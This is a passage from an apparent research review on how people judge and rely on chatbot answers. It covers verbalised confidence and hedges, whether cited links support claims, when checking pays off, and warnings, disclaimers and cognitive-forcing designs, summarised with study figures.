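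Most models seemed to keep their markers in a stable order, with rank correlations of at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models were fairly consistent in when they hedged, but much less consistent in which hedge they used. A reader can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges than from its choice of words.

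### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A developer can measure a model's confidence and have it write "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" to match. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much this would help. Their first experiment, which measured the calibration and discrimination gaps, used the models' default explanations. In the second, the explanations expressed one of the three levels of certainty, regardless of the model's real confidence. They then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In all, 301 people took part.

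| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini: ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's confidence closed 35% to 65% of the gap between people and the model in this ability, depending on the model. It also closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o mini, people's confidence ended up better calibrated than the model's own.

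These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Across all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, people's average ECE was 0.203 and their average AUC 0.649, which is a smaller improvement on the default explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would learn to read such a system better over time.

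The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models, people were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge.

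Matched wording improved people's judgement of the model, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants chose their answers after reading the model's, and most didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better option. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected.

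Developers can also train a model to choose its words based on their effect on a listener. In *LACIE* (2024), one model answers trivia questions and another plays a listener who accepts or rejects the answers. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects, so it encourages the model to sound sure only when the answer is right. In ordinary preference training, by contrast, human raters tended to mark down hedged answers.

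People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from models trained this way, and they accepted right answers as often as before. The trained models also said "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong. However, the test used trivia answers from 2024 models. Epistemic markers are also unstable, which is a reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over fully to other tasks.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

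In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early experiment on hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. In two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

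| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement or accuracy compared with the AI without hedges. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

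The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges can't have helped by marking the errors. They seem to have helped by leading people to other sources. Participants in the first-person group said they had based their answer on their own internet search 34% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 23% of the time when it wasn't. Those other sources were better than this AI, since the people without it, who nearly always searched the internet, were the most accurate.

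When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges cited the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a difficult question. This may help explain why first-person hedges had more effect, since someone who thinks nobody knows the answer has less reason to look elsewhere. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with ratings of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. A developer who wants people to keep using a product may therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though they are less effective.

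### Confidence that points the right way or the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared very informative confidence labels with very misleading ones. The 184 participants solved 20 five-option logic puzzles, answering each before and after a simulated AI gave advice with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high if it was right and low if it was wrong, which the researchers call calibrated. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

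The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The 20-point gain is closer to a best case than to what a real model would achieve, because on the calibrated puzzles every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong. Even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. On the miscalibrated puzzles the labels were completely reversed, which is worse than ordinary overconfidence.

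Participants rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 out of 4 compared with 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence didn't fit its answer. A simpler explanation is that they followed the confidence labels. When the AI was right and they had started out wrong, the odds ratio for rejecting its advice was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one. When the AI was wrong and they had started out right, the odds ratio for giving up their answer was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. People who followed the labels would do well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the others, even if they noticed no difference.

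The calibrated and miscalibrated sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so differences in difficulty could have affected the results. Accurate confidence may not always be the most effective, either. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight. But exaggerating confidence also makes errors more persuasive and misleads users about the system.

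### What people take "confidence" to mean

Users may not understand a confidence score the way researchers in laboratory studies do. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence. All eight wanted this information, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

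How a reader should respond to "85% confident" depends on which of these readings is right. If it means an 85% chance of being right, she should check anything important. If it means that 85% of the answer is accurate, she should look for the inaccurate part. If it means that the system has already checked the answer, she has no reason to check it again. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives some evidence that people can use a confidence display as a substitute for checking. In its experiment, a structured display of the model's uncertainty led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI.

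Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 81% had come across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, while 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. By contrast, 38% of people in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they always checked ChatGPT's answers. The American survey asked about seven specific ways of checking, which may have made it harder for people to say they always checked.

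The most common ways to check an AI's answer were to look for more information online, read the sources the AI provided and see what other people had written. Asking the AI how confident it was was among the least common. Yet 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question, and 77% about a legal one. People seem to want confidence information more than they seek it out, so showing it automatically would reach more of them than providing it only on request.

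The final study was an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of five indicators: a label for high or low confidence, the same information in a separate speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence.

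People found it very hard to tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and that of wrong ones at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence signal, the average rating was 3.77 when the signal showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though the two were unrelated in this experiment. Trust was highest with the simple labels and lowest with percentages, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. People were also more sceptical of the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw.

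The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The small differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. People who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average (0.57 points) than those who had seen low confidence (0.41).

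Confidence indicators could still be useful even though their effects disappeared after the reveal, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, and in everyday use nobody tells them a minute later. The more serious problem is that the effects were small even before the reveal. This is partly because each type of indicator came in a high and a low version, whose effects on trust could cancel out in the average. But even when high and low confidence were compared directly, perceived accuracy differed by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

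Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study responded much more strongly than those in Warren and colleagues' study, perhaps because they had a decision to make and saw 20 labelled answers in a row. Warren and colleagues showed each person one static screenshot and measured impressions rather than reliance, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the weak effects.

### When stated confidence improves reliance

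Whether hedges help depends on how often they fall on wrong answers rather than right ones. Suppose that a hedge on a wrong answer raises the reader's chance of ending up right by $G$, and a hedge on a right answer lowers it by $L$. The model is right with probability $a$, and it hedges a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and a share $h_r$ of its right ones. Its hedges then make readers more accurate on average if

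$$\frac{h_w}{h_r} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{L}{G}$$

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives rough values for $G$ and $L$. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, so $G$ is 8.4 points, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, so $L$ is 3.0 points. For an AI that is right half the time, the right-hand side is 0.36, so even random hedges help, as they did in the experiment. At 90% accuracy, hedges would have to be more than three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones to help, and at 95% almost seven times. These numbers come from an exploratory analysis and would differ with other readers and questions. But the more accurate a model is, the more selectively it has to hedge, so the same hedging habit could help users of a poor model and harm users of a better one.

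Hedges that usually mark wrong answers still aren't enough if they are rare. GPT-5.6 Sol gave five answers confidence scores below 90, and four of those answers were wrong. But a reader who checked only those five would have missed the other 22 errors.

A model's stated confidence also has to mean the same thing from one task to the next. Developers can partly achieve this by tying a few fixed phrases to measured confidence, instead of letting the model choose among dozens of hedges. They would still have to test the measurement on each kind of question, because calibration tends to be worse on unfamiliar ones. They would also have to tell readers what a confidence score means. "About 85 in 100 answers with this score are right" is harder to misunderstand than "85% confident", and makes it clear that nobody has checked this particular answer.

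Even a reader who understands the model's stated confidence perfectly needs a better source to consult when an answer is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues' participants recognised doubtful answers more often when the wording matched the model's confidence, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and their accuracy rose even though the hedges were random. For the traveller with the visa question, "I'm not sure" is useful if she reads it the day before her flight and can call the consulate, but at the gate it can only make her more worried about boarding.

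## Do explanations and sources help people catch wrong answers?

Chatbots usually add an explanation, or supporting details, to their answers, and often links too. Either could help a reader catch a mistake, because an explanation may contain a visible flaw and a link may lead to a page that contradicts the answer. Both can also make an answer look well founded to a reader who doesn't check them.

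### Testing explanations and links separately

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. In a pilot, fewer than half of participants had answered any given question correctly. Theta answered four of the eight correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether Theta was right.

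The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An explanation alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the links' effects on right and wrong answers was significant (p = 0.002). With neither aid, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions had tempting wrong answers.

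Links alone protected people best against wrong answers, but by these figures, they would make people more accurate overall than links with an explanation only if the LLM were right less than about 57% of the time. With an LLM that is right 90% of the time, people would be about five percentage points more accurate with both, assuming they responded to it as they did to Theta.

Most participants (189 of 308) opened none of the links, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

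When Theta was wrong, adding links to a bare answer also raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Worse links might therefore have raised confidence without correcting anyone, a risk Kim and colleagues warn about.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. But the contradictions arose naturally on three questions, and those questions may simply have been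 easier. About 70% agreement is also high for an answer that its own explanation contradicts, especially since every explanation was a single paragraph of under 180 words, where a contradiction is easier to spot than in a long report.

Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources sometimes helped. One participant discovered that ChatGPT had got a sum wrong because it had assumed the wrong size for a Go board.

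### Authority, links and support

Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller, "According to official guidance, you don't need a transit visa." The chatbot appeals to an authority but gives her nothing to check. If it adds a link to the consulate's website, she can read the page herself, but the page may cover only tourist visas. The source supports the claim only if it contains a rule that exempts travellers with her passport who are changing planes. Even then, the claim may be false because the rule is out of date.

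A model can write "according to official guidance" even when no such guidance exists. Software can test whether a link opens, but someone has to read the page, or trust another program to read it, to find out whether it supports the claim.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often real answers invoke authority and how often they include a link. They analysed 489,283 exchanges, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the answer made a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those answers, 31.9% used attribution language, such as references to research, reports or experts, and 1.33% contained a web address. The use of attribution language was almost uncorrelated with the presence of a web address.

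The real gap between attribution language and web addresses is probably smaller. In a small audit, only 67% of the answers that the software flagged for attribution language actually contained it, which would cut the ratio of attribution to addresses from 24:1 to about 16:1. The saved records may also have lost links that users saw. In these records, only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contain a web address, yet the Perplexity answers that Kim and colleagues collected came with 5 to 10 sources each.

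Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", or by disputing the answer or offering a correction. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had a rate above 70%. Users were also more likely to question answers that contained a web address, perhaps because sceptical users had asked for links.

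The logs don't record what users believed, or whether they opened a link or looked the answer up elsewhere, so someone who moved on without comment may have doubted the answer or already confirmed it. The 28.7% includes replies like "Are you sure?", which bring in no outside evidence, so it isn't a rate of verification. An LLM assigned the labels. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the LLM had missed.

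Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the chat, but their results vary widely. Nearly 95% of the Americans in Warren and colleagues' survey said they checked AI answers at least some of the time. But in Yun and Bickmore's (2025) survey about finding health information online, only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for this reported cross-checking the answers.

### How often citations support the claim

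A citation fails most obviously when the page doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links didn't open, and 3–13% had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine web archive had no record of them. The problem seems fairly easy to fix, because when the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three.

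A working link often doesn't support the claim beside it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specific claim, depending on the model. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

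A true claim can fail the measure that Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy. An LLM judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be stricter than a reader would be.

A similar problem occurs in everyday chats. Amani, Lee and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran their own tests (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026). When the chatbots searched the web, only 30–46% of their claims were immediately followed by a citation that supported them. Other claims had support in another citation or in a page that the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any of these pages. These are percentages of all claims, including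 those without a citation beside them, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39–77%.

A reader who finds nothing relevant behind a link has a reason to doubt the claim, but not enough to reject it. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims without any support scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

A reader who opens a cited study and finds that it agrees with the report may still miss an error, because another cited study may describe limits on the conclusion. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with all the documents each report cited. They looked for conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole, which they call smoothing. An LLM judge found material smoothing in 25–27% of conclusions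 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions.

### When an uncertain answer has the wrong source

Readers might open more sources if the answer expressed doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a 2025 workshop. The results are preliminary because the study had only six participants, who answered quiz questions using a chatbot that was right half the time. Half of the chatbot's answers included the phrase "I'm not sure", and every answer cited a page that either supported it or was clearly unrelated.

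Participants opened the source for 70% of the uncertain answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Across all answers, including those whose source nobody opened, the effects were much smaller:

| | Without "I'm not sure" | With "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers with a matching source | 63.3% | 56.7% |
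| Accepted answers with an unrelated source | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that stated uncertainty mainly reduces acceptance when the source doesn't match. But the reductions with matching and unrelated sources differ by only about three points, or two answers out of 60, and the paper reports no significance test. The figures also imply that people accepted nearly every answer whose unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only about 62% of those whose matching source they hadn't opened. This gap is hard to explain, because people who hadn't opened the source had little way of knowing whether it matched.

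The paper also doesn't report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. An answer with an unrelated source can still be right, so the pilot can't show whether the extra checking helped people catch errors. The increase in checking is the more promising result, and it fits the 2024 experiment in which first-person hedges led people to search the internet more often.

### When checking is worth the effort

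A check saves nothing if it misses the error, so whether it pays depends on its catch rate as well as on the stakes and the chance of a mistake:

$$e \times q \times L > c$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $q$ is the chance that the check catches an error, $L$ is the time lost to a mistake and $c$ is the time the check takes. For example, a mistake might lose a user 200 minutes, and a three-minute check might catch 80% of errors. If 5% of answers like this one are wrong, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If 1% are wrong, it saves 1.6 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. The break-even error rate is just under 1.9%.

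The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, and some of them would have found it without the link. With a catch rate of 37%, the same check would save 3.7 minutes at a 5% error rate, barely more than the time it takes. Links to irrelevant pages lower the catch rate further.

A more thorough check is worth making only if its added benefit outweighs the extra effort. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for teams of AI agents, and the same logic applies to people. Suppose the traveller could spend three minutes on a link, which catches 37% of errors, or 20 minutes calling the consulate, which catches 95%. At a 5% error rate, if a mistake would waste 200 minutes of her time, the call would prevent an average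 of 5.8 more minutes of loss than the link, which doesn't justify 17 more minutes of effort. If she would lose 2,000 minutes by being turned back at the border, the call would prevent an average of 58 more minutes of loss and would be worth making.

People seem to weigh some of these factors already. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) evaluated AI output more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, although they didn't always notice when they had stopped paying attention. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey considered the stakes, whether an answer was hard to judge from personal knowledge, and whether it seemed illogical. But when people in that survey didn't check an answer, it usually seemed to be because they lacked expertise. Checking takes such people longer and catches fewer errors, even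 though they may need it most.

### Checking as errors become rarer

As models improve, it makes sense to check them less. In the example with the three-minute check, a user facing a 5% error rate loses an average of 10 minutes per answer if she never checks and 5 if she always does (3 for the check and 2 for the errors it misses). At a 1% error rate, she loses 2 minutes if she never checks and 3.4 if she always does. If she then stops checking, she will accept wrong answers that she could have caught. Researchers would count those cases as overreliance, even though her decision not to check is reasonable.

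Even when errors are rare, checking is worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. At a 1% error rate, the three-minute check saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than 375 minutes. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* should have looked up their six cases even if the LLM had invented only one citation in a thousand, because the penalty for citing an invented case is so high. Users deciding whether to check should also consider harm to other people, such as the client, which they may overlook.

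Rarer errors are also harder to catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that this could make very accurate output more expensive to verify, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. If the error rate is 2% and the catch rate stays at 0.8, the three-minute check saves 3.2 minutes, slightly more than it takes. If people's attention slips and the catch rate falls to 0.5, the check saves only 2 minutes, which is less than it takes.

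AI answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less. The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results, on 4,326 searches. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Users have less reason to check the newer version's answers, but those who do will more often have to look beyond the linked pages.

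Automated checkers can reduce the work of checking citations, but when errors are rare, many of their flags are false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 80% of bad citations and 5% of good ones. If 20% of citations are bad, four in five flags are correct. If 1% are bad, only about one in seven is, and a user who has to investigate each flag may start ignoring them. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of LLMs as citation checkers, similarly concludes that they are useful mainly where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the flags.

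Users can do better by checking selectively, because an average error rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time overall, but 8% on the obscure tenth of a user's questions and about 0.2% on the rest. The three-minute check would save an average of 12.8 minutes on an obscure question and about 20 seconds on any other. A user who can recognise the obscure questions would therefore check only those, instead of checking nothing because the average saving across all questions is less than three minutes.

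Some evidence suggests that an interface can help people choose which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, participants using one of the uncertainty displays clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Without any display of uncertainty, the two rates did not differ significantly.

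## Do warnings, delays and tailored explanations improve reliance?

Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources opened none of the links beside the answers. Developers who can't count on users to check answers can change how they present them, for example by adding a warning, marking doubtful words, delaying the answer or tailoring the explanation to the user. Teachers can also train people before they use a chatbot. Many of these methods lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but it is much harder to do this without also leading them to reject more right ones.

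### A disclaimer, highlighted words and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three methods in a randomised experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars (403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans). They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice was bad, and right answers earned a small bonus.

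A control group saw ordinary advice, an answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group got hints instead of answers. On the reasoning questions, the hint argued for an option without naming it, and on the bean task it left out the final step of the calculation.

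The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's own answer. In the bean task, advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate, and as accepted if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: helpful advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
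| Reasoning: unhelpful advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Beans: helpful advice accepted | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Beans: unhelpful advice rejected | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55% |

All three methods reduced overreliance on the reasoning questions, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline significant. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people accepted helpful advice by the rate for unhelpful advice. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and only on the reasoning questions.

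This is weak evidence for disclaimers. The researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably have looked significant even if none of the methods worked. The ratio can also be misleading. Someone who accepted 2% of helpful advice and 1% of unhelpful advice would score 2, higher than any group in the experiment, despite rejecting nearly all the helpful advice. The disclaimer's result doesn't depend on this flaw, because people who saw the disclaimer accepted more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice.

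Rejecting unhelpful advice also didn't always lead to a right answer. People's first answers to the reasoning questions were right only 36% of the time, and the researchers counted it as good self-reliance when someone kept a wrong answer instead of switching to another wrong one. Final accuracy was 46% and didn't differ significantly between the groups. It would have been 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the LLM's.

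The disclaimer added hardly any time, highlighting took significantly longer, and hints took longest. On the beans, relative to the time spent on their first estimate, people with hints spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. They also accepted far less of the helpful advice, so many seem to have decided that the missing calculation wasn't worth the effort.

People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The researchers hadn't told them how the program chose which words to highlight, and a word's low probability can reflect a choice of phrasing rather than a doubtful fact.

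### Disclaimers in a classroom

An earlier study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tested warnings on real coursework. In a database course at a Canadian university, 199 students answered a question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder, such as one to double-check the analysis.

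The tutor was often unhelpful on this question, partly because it tended to agree with students' suggestions. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, but became more confident in them. Those who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Because revising tended to make answers worse, anything that discouraged students from following the tutor would have helped their marks. The study therefore can't show how much good advice a disclaimer might lead students to ignore.

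The researchers also varied what students read before they used the tutor. Some saw its complete instructions, some saw a summary of its goals and limits, and some read an unrelated text. Neither disclosure significantly improved marks. Students who read the complete instructions gained less unwarranted confidence and were less likely to paste the question straight into the chat. But students who saw either disclosure expected the tutor to be more helpful and were more disappointed afterwards.

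Several students didn't want to do any checking. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

Disclaimers may also work less well outside short experiments. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues list a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment on false health claims did not affect trust.

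### Making people think first

Hints are a mild example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick judgements and makes them think before they see or accept advice. The method comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or are asked to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence.

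In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice before seeing them.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time, and the forcing groups found it 27% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

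Forcing didn't improve results overall. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so these averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, falling from about 72% to 67%.

People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors. A developer who chose a design by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that prevents the fewest errors. Forcing may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. But on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

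In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on LLM output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and planted an error in three of the tasks. Before judging the work, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. A control group did neither.

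According to the paper's summary, the assumptions exercise was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but the results don't clearly support this. People who did the exercise accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who did the "what if" exercise, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's traits and differences between tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. The groups already had similar traits, so this adjustment shouldn't have reversed the result, and one of the analyses may contain an error. People also found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although it did worse in the unadjusted comparison.

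One of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs has people answer before they see the advice. Experiments that already use this procedure may therefore underestimate how readily ordinary chatbot users accept what they read.

### Help that adapts to the user's trust

Pauses and explanations might burden users less if they appeared only when a user was likely to misjudge the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering school science questions and doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing a simulated AI's advice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

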